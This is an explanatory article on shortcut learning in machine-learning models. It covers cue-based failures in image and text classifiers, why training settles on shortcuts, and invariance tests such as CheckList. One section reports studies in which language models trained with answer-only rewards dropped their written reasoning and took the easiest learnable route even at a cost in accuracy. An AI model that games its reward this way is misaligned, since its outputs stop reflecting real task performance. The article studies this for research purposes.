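# Shortcut learning in machine-learning models and four kinds of test that expose it

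## What a shortcut is and why ordinary test scores miss it

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model gets the right answers, on its training data and on new data of the same kind, by using a rule that its designers did not want. The rule relies on something that usually accompanies the right answer, so the model makes mistakes when the two no longer occur together. Researchers also call the problem spurious correlation, dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was in fact watching the questioners' faces.

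### Stars and moons

The standard small example comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), in which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a plain three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, a star sat in the top right or bottom left corner, and a moon in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and category. It had learned to classify the objects by position, whereas almost any person would have used shape.

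The first of those two tests is an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test, which uses held-out examples from the same distribution as the training data. In practice, researchers shuffle a dataset, set part of it aside for testing and train on the rest. The second test involves a distribution shift, meaning that the test data come from a different distribution than the training data.

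Geirhos and colleagues use the example to sort decision rules into nested classes. The widest class contains every possible rule. Most of these are non-solutions, such as "call it a star if any pixel is white", which fails because moons have white pixels too. The next class contains the rules that fit the training pictures. Some of these overfit, meaning they get the training pictures right but new pictures of the same kind wrong. The third class contains the rules that also pass the i.i.d. test. The example has at least three of these: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The innermost class is the intended solution, shape, which keeps working when position and size vary. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the i.i.d. test but fall outside the innermost class.

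No i.i.d. test can separate the three rules, because all of them pass it. A shifted test can separate them, but only if it changes a feature that one of the shortcuts relies on. For example, pictures with random sizes would make the pixel-counting rule fail, but the position rule would still get a perfect score.

### A correlation in the data, a rule in the model

The toy example relies on common sense to decide what is "intended", and Geirhos and colleagues admit that this is subjective. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) defines the terms more formally. It treats a task as a mapping from a set of input features to a target, for instance from the visible properties of a photo to the label "waterbird". The relevant features are those that solve the task in the way its designer wants. A correlation between the target and any other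 input feature is spurious. A shortcut occurs only when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

An intended feature is a part of the input that the designer wants the model to base its decision on. A cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer but does not make it right, such as the water behind a duck. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but relies on a cue.

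The definition of a shortcut does not depend on how strongly the cue correlates with the label, though this is disputed. Ye and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, call an attribute spurious when it is "non-predictive" of the label, such as an attribute that appears in two different classes. Steinmann and colleagues object that this leaves out cues that track the label perfectly. The objection seems right, because position was a shortcut in the stars-and-moons data and tracked the label perfectly.

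A cue in the data is a shortcut only if the model relies on it. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on a widely used collection of children's chest X-rays, giving it only properties of the image files, such as their dimensions, size and compression settings. Inside the training pool, it told pneumonia from normal with a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.992. On the collection's official test split it scored 0.496, which is about chance. The training pool therefore contains a nearly perfect cue, but Vangala and colleagues say their experiment does not settle whether any image network relies on it. Their results give some reason to doubt it, because eight pretrained image networks still ranked the official test images well, scoring 0.89 to 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. That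 would be hard to do with the file cue alone.

*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), which studies detectors of fake speech, separates the same two steps in its procedure. It uses statistics on the speech corpus to establish the correlation, then requires evidence from controlled changes to the sound that the model has learned it.

Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish correlations by their source. A world-induced correlation holds outside the dataset too, as waterbirds really do spend more of their time near water. A sampling-induced correlation comes from how someone collected the data. In their example, the waterbird photos carry a photographer's signature and the landbird photos don't. The file cue in the X-rays looks sampling-induced, since pneumonia doesn't affect a compression setting. Careful data collection can remove a cue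 like the signature, but not the link between waterbirds and water, because a faithful sample of the world would still show it.

It is also impossible to tell from the data alone which correlations are spurious. If the task were to name the habitat in the photo, the background would be the intended feature and the bird would be the cue, even though the photo was the same. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives an example outside image recognition. Tides and the brightness of the night are correlated because both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious, but it is stable and could be useful for prediction. Calling a rule a shortcut is therefore partly a claim about what the designer wanted and the conditions in which the model has to work.

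### The bird example in numbers

The birds come from Waterbirds, a research dataset for studying this problem. A made-up version with round numbers shows what happens to the scores. It has 10,000 photos, each labeled landbird or waterbird. In 9,500 (95%), the bird appears against its usual background. In the other 500, the background doesn't match the bird, as with a duck in a forest or a woodpecker over a lake.

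A rule that uses only the background is right exactly when the background matches the bird, so its accuracy equals the share of matching photos in the test. The table compares it with two other rules.

| Rule | i.i.d. test | Backgrounds balanced | The 500 conflicting photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the background | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Reads only the bird, and errs on 1 photo in 20 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
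| Reads the bird in the 60% of photos where it is clear, and the background in the rest | 98% | 80% | 60% |

The first two rules tie on the i.i.d. test, although one of them uses no information about the bird. The third scores higher than both (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98, if clear and unclear birds are spread evenly over the backgrounds). Anyone who picks models by their i.i.d. score will therefore choose a model that relies on the background in four photos out of ten. Real models probably resemble the third rule more often than the first, which is one reason to ask how much a model relies on a cue, not just whether it does.

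The i.i.d. test contains some evidence against the background rule. A test of 1,000 photos would include about 50 conflicting ones, and the rule would get only those wrong. Sorting the errors by background would make this pattern obvious, but the average score alone doesn't show it. Sorting works only because the cue is imperfect. The stars-and-moons data had no conflicting pictures, so the experimenters had to make new ones.

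Medical imaging has a real counterpart to the three columns. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) scores each method on an original test set, a balanced set with no correlation between the label and the confounder, and an inverted set in which 95% of the images show combinations of the two that were rare in training. A two-way classifier that used only the confounder would get roughly 5% of the inverted set right. A method that prevents reliance on the shortcut should score about the same on all three sets.

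### A random split puts the cue in both halves

Researchers usually guard against a misleading score by testing the model on data it has not seen. This does little to expose a shortcut, because a random split leaves the cue about equally common in the training and test data.

*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) describes a case involving article length. In a corpus of Urdu news, the fake articles averaged 117 words and the real ones 35, largely because the real ones were short wire dispatches. Haroon fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual text model, on a random 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest. The model reached an F1 score of 0.929 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Haroon then tested it, without further training, on a second corpus that had nearly equal numbers of real and fake articles, with lengths of about 160 to 170 words in both classes. The model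 labelled 99.7% of these articles fake, and its accuracy was 0.501.

A rule like "long means fake" would produce that result, but the result does not prove that the model used one. When Haroon cut every article in the first corpus to 50 words and trained again, F1 fell only to 0.922, so the model must have had other features that worked nearly as well on that corpus. The cap may also have left some of the difference in length, since the real articles averaged 35 words. The two corpora also differ in subject matter and sources. A more direct check would have been to shorten the articles in the second corpus and see whether the labels moved towards "real", but Haroon's thirteen experiments do not include it.

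*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audits a popular English collection that combines real articles from one news agency with fake ones from a set of flagged outlets. A classifier that saw only the "subject" field scored a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a held-out split, because the real and fake articles shared no subject labels. After Verma removed that field, the agency's name and the duplicate articles, a simple word-counting model still reached 0.981, and DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, reached 0.9993.

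Verma next tested the models on topics that were kept out of training. DistilBERT's F1 fell to 0.26. Correcting for the lower share of fake articles in the new test raised the score to 0.69, still far below the word-counting model's 0.91. This failure was not visible in the validation score, which developers use to choose a model. That score was 0.9995, on data from the same pool as the training data. On a separately built collection of short political claims, every model ranked true and false statements at close to chance. As Verma acknowledges, this last comparison changes the length of the text as well as its source, from articles of about 400 words to claims of about 18, so the shortcut may not explain the whole collapse.

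Verma also split the data by date, training on older articles and testing on newer ones. DistilBERT still scored 0.992, so this split exposed almost nothing, even though many people would consider it a stricter test than a random split. The score probably stayed high because the publishers' house styles did not change over the period. Test data can differ from the training data in some respect, such as date, and still contain the cue.

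XLM-RoBERTa and DistilBERT both date from around 2019, so these scores don't measure how well the large language models of 2026 perform. The point about the split applies to any model because it follows from how the test data was created.

### Four kinds of test

To expose a shortcut, a test must deliberately stop the cue from predicting the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues say such a test should have a clear distribution shift, a well-defined right answer, and enough difficulty that most current models struggle. The third requirement matters more for a benchmark than for a diagnosis, and a test can stop meeting it as models improve. Four kinds of test fit this description.

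| Kind of test | What the tester changes | What stays fixed | Correct response | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance test | Something irrelevant to the answer | Everything the answer should depend on | The same answer as before | The answer changes, more often than it does when the same input is simply run again |
| Counterfactual intervention | One named factor, set to another value | All other factors | The response that the tester predicted beforehand from the intended rule | The response departs from the prediction in direction or size, or does not come |
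| Tail stress | The mix of cases, towards groups, facts or outputs that are rare in training | The task and the standard of correctness | About the same accuracy as on common cases | Accuracy on the rare cases falls well below the rest |
| Compositional stress | The way familiar parts combine | The parts, each of which the model saw in training | The right answer for the new combination | The model handles the parts in familiar combinations and fails on the new one |

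All four tests apply to the bird photos. Brightening a photo, or swapping the forest behind a woodpecker for a lake, is an invariance test. Replacing the woodpecker with a duck and keeping the forest is a counterfactual intervention, where the label is expected to flip. Scoring the model on only the 500 conflicting photos is tail stress. If someone first deletes those 500 from the training data, the same photos become a compositional test, because the model has seen ducks and forests but never the two together.

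The first two kinds of test, invariance tests and counterfactual interventions, are easy to confuse because both involve editing an input and comparing the model's answers. In an invariance test, the tester only has to judge that the edit should not change the answer. The edit can alter many things at once, as a paraphrase does, and when it does, a failure does not show which change was responsible. In a counterfactual intervention, the tester changes one chosen factor and predicts its effect on the answer. The two also catch different faults. A classifier that labels every photo "waterbird" passes every invariance test, but it fails a counterfactual intervention in which the tester replaces a duck with a woodpecker and expects a new label. A test can be both kinds, as when the tester changes only the background and predicts that the answer will stay the same.

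The requirements in the column of things that stay fixed are the hardest to meet. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* warns that some changes to a recording, such as filtering out part of its spectrum, may damage legitimate evidence while removing a suspected cue, so a drop in performance could come from either loss. A clumsily pasted bird poses the same problem. A failure caused by a flaw in the test rather than by the model's rule is a test artefact.

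The four kinds of test have separate origins. Invariance tests on text use ideas from software testing, notably through a method called CheckList. Counterfactual interventions come from causal inference and fairness research, and tail stress comes from subgroup analysis in medicine and other fields. Compositional stress comes from older arguments about how people understand sentences they have never heard.

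*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) sorts the same tests differently. It describes three types of stress test, which check an explicit expectation about a model on specially designed inputs. A stratified test divides an ordinary test set by some feature and compares the scores of the parts. A shifted test reports the average score on examples from a new distribution. A contrastive test compares the model's outputs within matched sets, each made up of an input and altered versions of it.

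Their types describe how testers build and score the test set, while the four kinds above are defined by what changes and what should happen, so the two schemes don't match one to one. Contrastive tests include both invariance tests and counterfactual interventions. Tail stress is usually stratified, but it is shifted when someone collects new rare examples. Compositional stress is mostly a shifted test. An invariance test can also be shifted, if the tester adds noise to a whole set of images and reports only the new average, but this leaves out changes in individual answers. If a model gets 90 of 100 photos right both before and after the noise, up to 20 answers may have flipped, ten from wrong to right and ten from right to wrong, and only a photo-by-photo comparison would show it.

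D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model several times, varying only arbitrary details such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. The copies scored almost alike on i.i.d. tests but quite differently on stress tests. This is a sign of what they call underspecification, where many different rules fit the data equally well and training picks among them more or less arbitrarily.

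## Why training settles on shortcuts

Training adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs on the training examples match the right answers. It has no access to the designer's intent, so a shortcut that fits the examples does as well as the intended rule. This makes shortcuts possible but doesn't explain why training so often ends with one. Researchers have proposed several causes, which call for different remedies. If the shortcut uses a cue that carries information the rest of the input lacks, someone has to change the data. If a training run happened to reach one of many rules that fit the examples equally well, a second run might reach a better one. Models also fail for reasons that don't involve a cue, such as too few examples of rare cases or a failure to combine familiar parts.

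### Cues that carry real information

Sometimes the rule with the best i.i.d. score has to use the cue. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because the designer's two goals, a high score and a rule that works in deployment, conflict. In one of their examples, a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have based that judgment on information missing from the photo, such as the patient's history. A network that ignored the ink would lose real evidence and score worse on test photos from the same source. In deployment, though, the network is supposed to help make the diagnosis, so nobody will have drawn the ink yet.

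The bird example contained a mild version of this conflict, because the rule that fell back on the background when the bird was unclear had the highest i.i.d. score. More data of the same kind doesn't resolve a structural conflict, since it only gives a more precise measure of how useful the cue is.

In many other tasks, the intended rule could reach the top i.i.d. score on its own. A clear photo of a duck, for example, contains everything needed to identify the duck without using the water around it. When a model relies on the water anyway, there must be another cause.

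### Many rules with the same score

Underspecification is one candidate. D'Amour and colleagues define it using risk, which is the average penalty that a rule f incurs on data from the training distribution:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The risk of a rule f is the expected value of the penalty ℓ(f(X), Y), where X is an input and Y is its correct label. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return any of many rules whose risk is close to the lowest the model can reach. The i.i.d. test can't distinguish between these rules, because it only estimates the same risk again.

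The same paper gives an example from epidemic forecasting. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. Setting β = 0.3 and D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both pairs fit the early data, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and less than 5% with the second. Which pair a fitting procedure returns depends on where it starts.

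D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks by comparing retrained copies that differed only in the random seed. They checked whether a copy's i.i.d. score predicted its stress-test score, and whether the differences between copies were too systematic to be sampling noise. The table gives some of their results for two image networks, ResNet-50 and BiT, and a text model, BERT.

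| Task and model | Copies | i.i.d. result | Stress test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photos, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated photos: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Classifying photos, BiT | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Photos with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| Rating sentence similarity, BERT | 100 | Correlation with human ratings between 0.87 and 0.90 | Correlation with job statistics on gender between 0.3 and 0.7 |
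| Working out what a pronoun refers to, BERT | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with job statistics on gender between 0.26 and 0.51 |

The two BERT tests check for a gender shortcut. For sentence similarity, the researchers paired a sentence about a doctor walking with the same sentence about a woman and with the same sentence about a man. A model without the shortcut should rate the two pairs as equally similar. The researchers measured how closely the gap for each occupation followed the share of women who work in it. The gap followed that share closely in some copies and only weakly in others. Accuracy on the ordinary test was almost unrelated to how closely a copy followed the statistics (rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08), so choosing the most accurate copy would not have avoided the shortcut.

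A test on hospital records gave more direct evidence that a model can rely on a cue it doesn't need. Researchers suspected that a model for predicting acute kidney injury used the time of day at which staff ordered blood tests. To check, they shifted the recorded times and removed the blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Two copies of the model that differed only in their random seed changed many of their decisions, but mostly at different points in the patients' records. In a preliminary follow-up, a version trained without any timestamps matched the original's i.i.d. performance, so the timestamps, unlike the surgical ink, apparently added no useful information to the rest of the record.

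D'Amour and colleagues use these experiments to distinguish two causes of failure. If copies of a model trained with different seeds fail a stress test to very different degrees, that points to underspecification, meaning the data left the choice of cue open. If all the copies fail in the same way, that points to structural conflict, meaning the data force every good model to use the cue.

The first half of this inference is stronger than the second. If one copy reaches the same i.i.d. score with much less reliance on the cue, strong reliance was not necessary. But a uniform decline doesn't show that it was necessary, because every copy might share a tendency unrelated to the information in the cue. The ResNet-50 results also show that one failure can combine a shared decline with differences between copies. Pixelation lowered the copies' scores by 56 points on average, with a standard deviation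 of only 2.4 points across copies, so most of the loss was common to all of them.

ResNet-50 and BERT are old models now, and comparing seeds is hard to repeat on the largest language models of 2026 because it requires training many copies, and even one pretraining run is very expensive. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that a stress test result describes one trained copy, not its architecture or training method, and that warning still applies when only one copy exists.

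### A preference for easy features

Training might also consistently favour some features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. The boundary needs one piece if all the positive examples lie to the right of zero and all the negative ones to the left, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

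They built datasets with one simple feature, while every other feature had five bands. Any single feature was enough for perfect accuracy. After training, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples to break its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the other features at once did not change their accuracy, even when there were 249.

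In an image version, each picture showed a handwritten digit above a vehicle, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. They could have used the vehicle, since one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when the vehicles were its only cue.

These results show that a uniform failure does not require a structural conflict, because the complex features were just as informative as the simple one. In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature noisy, so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time, while the complex features remained perfect predictors. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on the i.i.d. test. Without that feature in the data, they reached 100%. Relying on the shortcut therefore lowered the i.i.d. score, and a broad search over training settings did not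 stop the networks from relying on it.

The evidence is weaker for real datasets. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that real cues, such as backgrounds, tend to be simple by their definition, but researchers can feasibly count the straight pieces only for features they have built themselves. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) offers partial support from real images. Models trained on Waterbirds and on a set of everyday photos depended on only a small number of directions in the input. This is consistent with simplicity bias, but those directions could in principle describe the bird as well as the background.

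*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature that earlier work had often mixed together: predictivity, which is how often the feature indicates the correct label, and availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In a picture of a bird, the background may be less predictive than the bird's shape but more available, because it covers more of the picture.

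To vary the two independently, they generated data from a pair of hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. The core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature did so no more often than that. They embedded both numbers in 100-dimensional inputs and made the shortcut more available by scaling up its signal. In other experiments, they made the core feature less available by passing it through extra nonlinear layers.

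Some reliance on the shortcut was reasonable in these data, because two imperfect signals together can be better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore worked out how much the statistically best classifier would rely on the shortcut, and subtracted this from the trained model's reliance. The difference, which they call the shortcut bias, excludes any reliance that a structural conflict would explain.

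When two features were equally predictive, the networks were clearly biased towards the more available one. They also relied on it when it was less predictive, if the difference in availability was large enough. The bias grew with the number of layers and was much stronger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones. In an image test, the label was linked to the colors of a circle and a square, and the researchers varied the sizes of the shapes. An 18-layer image network relied more on the larger shape's color, even when that color was less predictive of the label.

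In both the mathematical analysis and the experiments, the bias is absent in linear networks and present in networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type. The analysis relies on several approximations and covers only two-layer networks, so it is better evidence about where the bias comes from than about its size in a large model.

### How optimization gives a cue too much weight

The explanations so far assume that the intended feature is an imperfect predictor or hard to extract. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why models use a cue even when the intended feature predicts the label perfectly and is easy to extract. They studied linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add the results and choose a class by the sign of the total.

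We can reduce the bird photos to this form. Let y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The intended feature, the bird, always equals y. The cue, the background, equals y in 95% of the photos and −y in the other 5%. If the model puts weight w₁ on the bird and w₂ on the background, the score in favor of the right class is w₁ + w₂ when the two match and w₁ − w₂ when they conflict.

The max-margin classifier, a plausible result of training, uses the smallest weights that give every training photo a score of at least 1 for its correct class. Here that requires w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. This gives the background no weight, however common the matching photos are. But when Nagarajan and colleagues added a similar cue to a handwritten-digit task and reversed it in the test, a max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily as the cue's correlation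 with the correct class in training grew. They trace such failures to two kinds of imbalance, or skew, in the data.

Statistical skew comes from the different numbers of matching and conflicting photos, and it matters because real training stops after a limited time. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, which is the total penalty on the training data. One convenient choice of loss for the bird photos is:

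L = 0.95·e^−(w₁ + w₂) + 0.05·e^−(w₁ − w₂)

If both weights start at zero, w₁ initially grows at a rate of 1 and w₂ at a rate of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so the background at first gets almost as much weight as the bird. Later, the conflicting photos account for a growing share of the loss, which slows w₂. It levels off at ½·ln(0.95/0.05), or about 1.47, where the two groups' gradients on w₂ cancel. The weight on the bird continues to rise, but only with the logarithm of training time.

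| Weight on the background, relative to the bird | Training time needed (steps × step size) |
|---|---|
| One half | about 28 |
| One quarter | about 800 |
| One tenth | about 5.7 million |

The classifier labels every training photo correctly from the first step onward, so someone watching only training accuracy would see no reason to keep training. It will still misclassify a conflicting photo if the background signal is strong enough. At time 28, a signal twice as strong as in training is enough. If the two groups were the same size, their pulls on w₂ would cancel from the start and the background would never get any weight.

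The second imbalance is geometric skew, which affects even a classifier trained for an unlimited time. It arises because photos differ in how clearly they show the bird, and a large group usually contains more extreme cases than a small one. Suppose the intended feature is 0.1y in the least clear of the matching photos and y in the least clear of the few conflicting photos. The two requirements are now 0.1w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1.

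A classifier that ignored the background would need w₁ = 10 to give the unclear photo a score of 1. The max-margin classifier also uses the background to score that photo, so it needs only w₁ ≈ 1.82 and w₂ ≈ 0.82. But it misclassifies any new conflicting photo in which the bird's feature is below about 0.45, even though the bird alone would always give the right answer.

Nagarajan and colleagues show that, in a narrow set of easy tasks they define, linear classifiers do not rely on the cue when both skews are absent. In these tasks, for example, the cue can take only two values in training, and among photos with the same label it must be independent of how the bird looks. However, they also observed the effects of the skews in neural networks, on altered versions of standard image datasets.

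This is compatible with the finding by Hermann and colleagues that linear models have little shortcut bias, because they measured reliance beyond that of the statistically best classifier, in data where both features were imperfect, whereas here any weight on the background is too much. Availability also matters in the linear example. If the background signal were three times as strong in every photo, its contribution to the score would at first grow nine times as fast, and the classifier would get the conflicting photos wrong early in training.

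In *Don't Blame Dataset Shift!* (2023), Puli and colleagues put more of the blame on the loss function. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps rewarding larger margins after the model has classified everything correctly. The model can therefore give more weight to a cue that enlarges the margin on most examples, even if the cue adds no information. They argue that training should aim for equal margins on all examples, and they propose loss functions that discourage large differences between margins.

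### Memorizing the exceptions

Conflicting photos should in principle correct a shortcut, because the background rule gets them wrong. But a large network can instead keep the rule and memorize the exceptions one by one.

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa and colleagues made models much larger than they needed to be to fit all the training data. Average test accuracy improved, but accuracy on minority groups, such as waterbirds on land, got worse. Their explanation is that training favors solutions that require less memorization.

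Suppose that, among 10,000 training photos, a rule based on the background gets 500 wrong, and a rule based on the bird gets 800 wrong because some birds are blurred or hidden. A network that uses the background then has to memorize 500 photos, while one that uses the bird has to memorize 800, so training can favor the background. Both networks reach perfect training accuracy, but memorizing a photo of one duck in a forest doesn't help a network classify another.

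Sagawa and colleagues found that giving extra weight to the minority examples did not fix the problem in large models, but discarding part of the majority did. This may be because discarding photos leaves the model fewer to memorize if it uses the bird rule. Suppose the training set keeps only 500 of the matching photos alongside the 500 exceptions. A model that uses the background rule must still memorize all 500 exceptions, but one that uses the bird rule, at the same error rate as before, must memorize only about 80 photos.

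The networks in the noisy-feature experiment by Shah and colleagues seem to show the same behavior. They used a feature that could predict only 95% of the labels. Their accuracy was about 95% on test data but mostly above 99% on training data, so they must have fitted most of the remaining training examples in a way that did not carry over to new ones.

### Rewarding the answer and not the route

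Large language models are trained differently, but their training leaves similar gaps. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it, and the loss depends only on the probability it gives to the token that actually follows. The model can reduce the loss by using anything in the earlier text that helps predict this token, whether or not a person would accept it as a reason. For example, if word problems that contain "altogether" usually call for addition, the word itself is a useful cue.

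The seed experiments suggest that here, too, pretraining can leave open which cue a model uses. BERT learned by filling in hidden words, a task closely related to next-token prediction. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of it with different random seeds and ran them on StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes in language models. Their overall scores differed by 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard at the time.

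Many developers then use reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and it usually gets a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) notes that developers rarely reward the reasoning itself, because this is difficult in practice, and that leaving it unrewarded may lead to poor reasoning strategies.

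Training that rewards only the final answer can reinforce shortcuts. Suppose a model writes four solutions to a problem. One reaches the right answer by a valid derivation, another reaches it by matching the problem to a familiar pattern, and the other two are wrong. Right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0. A common type of algorithm subtracts the average reward, here 0.5, from each solution's reward. Both correct solutions get +0.5, so training makes both methods more likely. If pattern matching succeeds more often across the training problems, it will receive more of the total credit.

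Some evidence suggests that this kind of training mostly selects among approaches already available from pretraining. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyzes several families of models token by token and concludes that reinforcement learning helps with mathematics only at a small number of decisive points, where it makes the model more likely to choose the right continuation. It also reports that a method without reinforcement learning can produce the same correction. If this is right, the available approaches would include pattern matching learned in pretraining, and a reward for the final answer would not discourage it when it produces the right answer.

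*Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance* (2025) shows more clearly that training favors what is easy to learn. Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues trained six language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on mathematics, coding and logic problems. One version of the reward required written reasoning before the answer. The other accepted several formats, including an answer alone. Under the flexible reward, every run ended with the model giving only the answer.

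Dropping the reasoning usually lowered accuracy. Models scored lower with the flexible reward than with the strict one in 21 of 24 comparisons. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the flexible reward lowered the largest model's score from 94.6% to 86.4% but slightly raised the smallest model's, from 72.4% to 73.1%.

Sanyal and colleagues also rewarded three formats of increasing complexity. When a response could satisfy all three at once, the models learned the easiest first and the others later, although Sanyal and colleagues write in their introduction that the models never learned the hardest. The models still learned the easiest first when the hardest earned four times as much reward. When a response could satisfy only one format, and all three earned the same reward, every run settled on the easiest.

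These experiments concern output format, so they do not show that rewarding final answers produces wrong reasoning. Omitting the written steps is also not strictly a shortcut, since a model can do so without relying on a cue in the question. But as in the results of Shah and colleagues, training settled on the option that was easiest to learn, even where a harder one would have led to higher accuracy.

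How far training moves the model from its original state also seems to matter. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from their starting values, as measured by KL divergence. The model that Sanyal and colleagues tested learned the answer-only format with a weak penalty but not with one three times as strong, where its reward also stayed lower.

*RL's Razor* reports that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to find the solutions to a new task that stay closest to the original model. The two findings are compatible, because the nearest solution that earns a high reward may still be further away than a strong penalty allows. Together they suggest that such a penalty can keep a model from drifting into a new shortcut. The penalty would not remove a shortcut that the model already used when reinforcement learning began.

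## Invariance tests: changing what should not matter

In an invariance test, the tester changes an input in a way that preserves the right answer, then compares the model's outputs on the two versions. The score is the share of inputs for which the answer changed. For example, to test a model that rates the sentiment of tweets about airlines, a tester could replace "Cuba" with "Canada" wherever it appears and count how many ratings change.

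The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, so the test works on unlabeled data, which is much easier to collect. But the score doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes.

### Choosing the edit

Deciding whether an edit preserves the right answer requires judgment about the task, because the correlations in a dataset can't show it. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows why with a toy set of short food reviews. Suppose the reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi. The word "pizza" then correlates with positive reviews, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change whether a review is positive. Now suppose that half the positive reviews and half the negative ones contain a negation such as "wasn't". Negation then has no correlation with sentiment, but adding it to "the pizza was delicious" reverses the meaning.

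A tester who edited only the uncorrelated words would assume that changing the negation was harmless and would never check whether the model relies on "pizza". If the tester misjudges an edit and it changes the right answer, a change in the model's output is not evidence of a shortcut.

### CheckList

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) made this procedure part of CheckList, a general method for testing language software using only its inputs and outputs. The user lists the abilities a task requires, such as handling names, typos or negation, and writes up to three types of test for each.

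Another kind of test, the minimum functionality test, uses a set of simple examples with known answers, such as short sentences that contain a negation. A directional expectation test edits the input in a way that should move the prediction in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its rating more positive.

In late 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling. The table gives the failure rates on the invariance tests, which used real tweets about airlines. A test counted as a failure only if the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, which excluded tiny shifts from one rating to another.

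| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a neutral word with another neutral word | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% |
| Add a random link or user name | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Swap two neighboring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Change a location | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Change a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |

Some of the other tests had much higher failure rates. All three services failed at least 90% of the time on sentences with a negation at the end, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Adding a negative phrase to a tweet made Google's score noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases.

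These figures are nearly seven years old and don't describe the current services. The team behind Microsoft's service had already tested it thoroughly, but after about five hours with the method they found many bugs they hadn't known about.

### Invariance as a formal condition

It isn't obvious from a list of failure rates how passing these tests would affect a model's accuracy on new data. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, approached this question by defining the requirement formally. Let Z be the thing that should not matter, such as the background of a photo. Let X(z) be the input that we would have seen if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

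f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, with possible exceptions that have probability zero. A photo and its edited copy are one such pair, so an invariance test checks the condition on a sample of cases.

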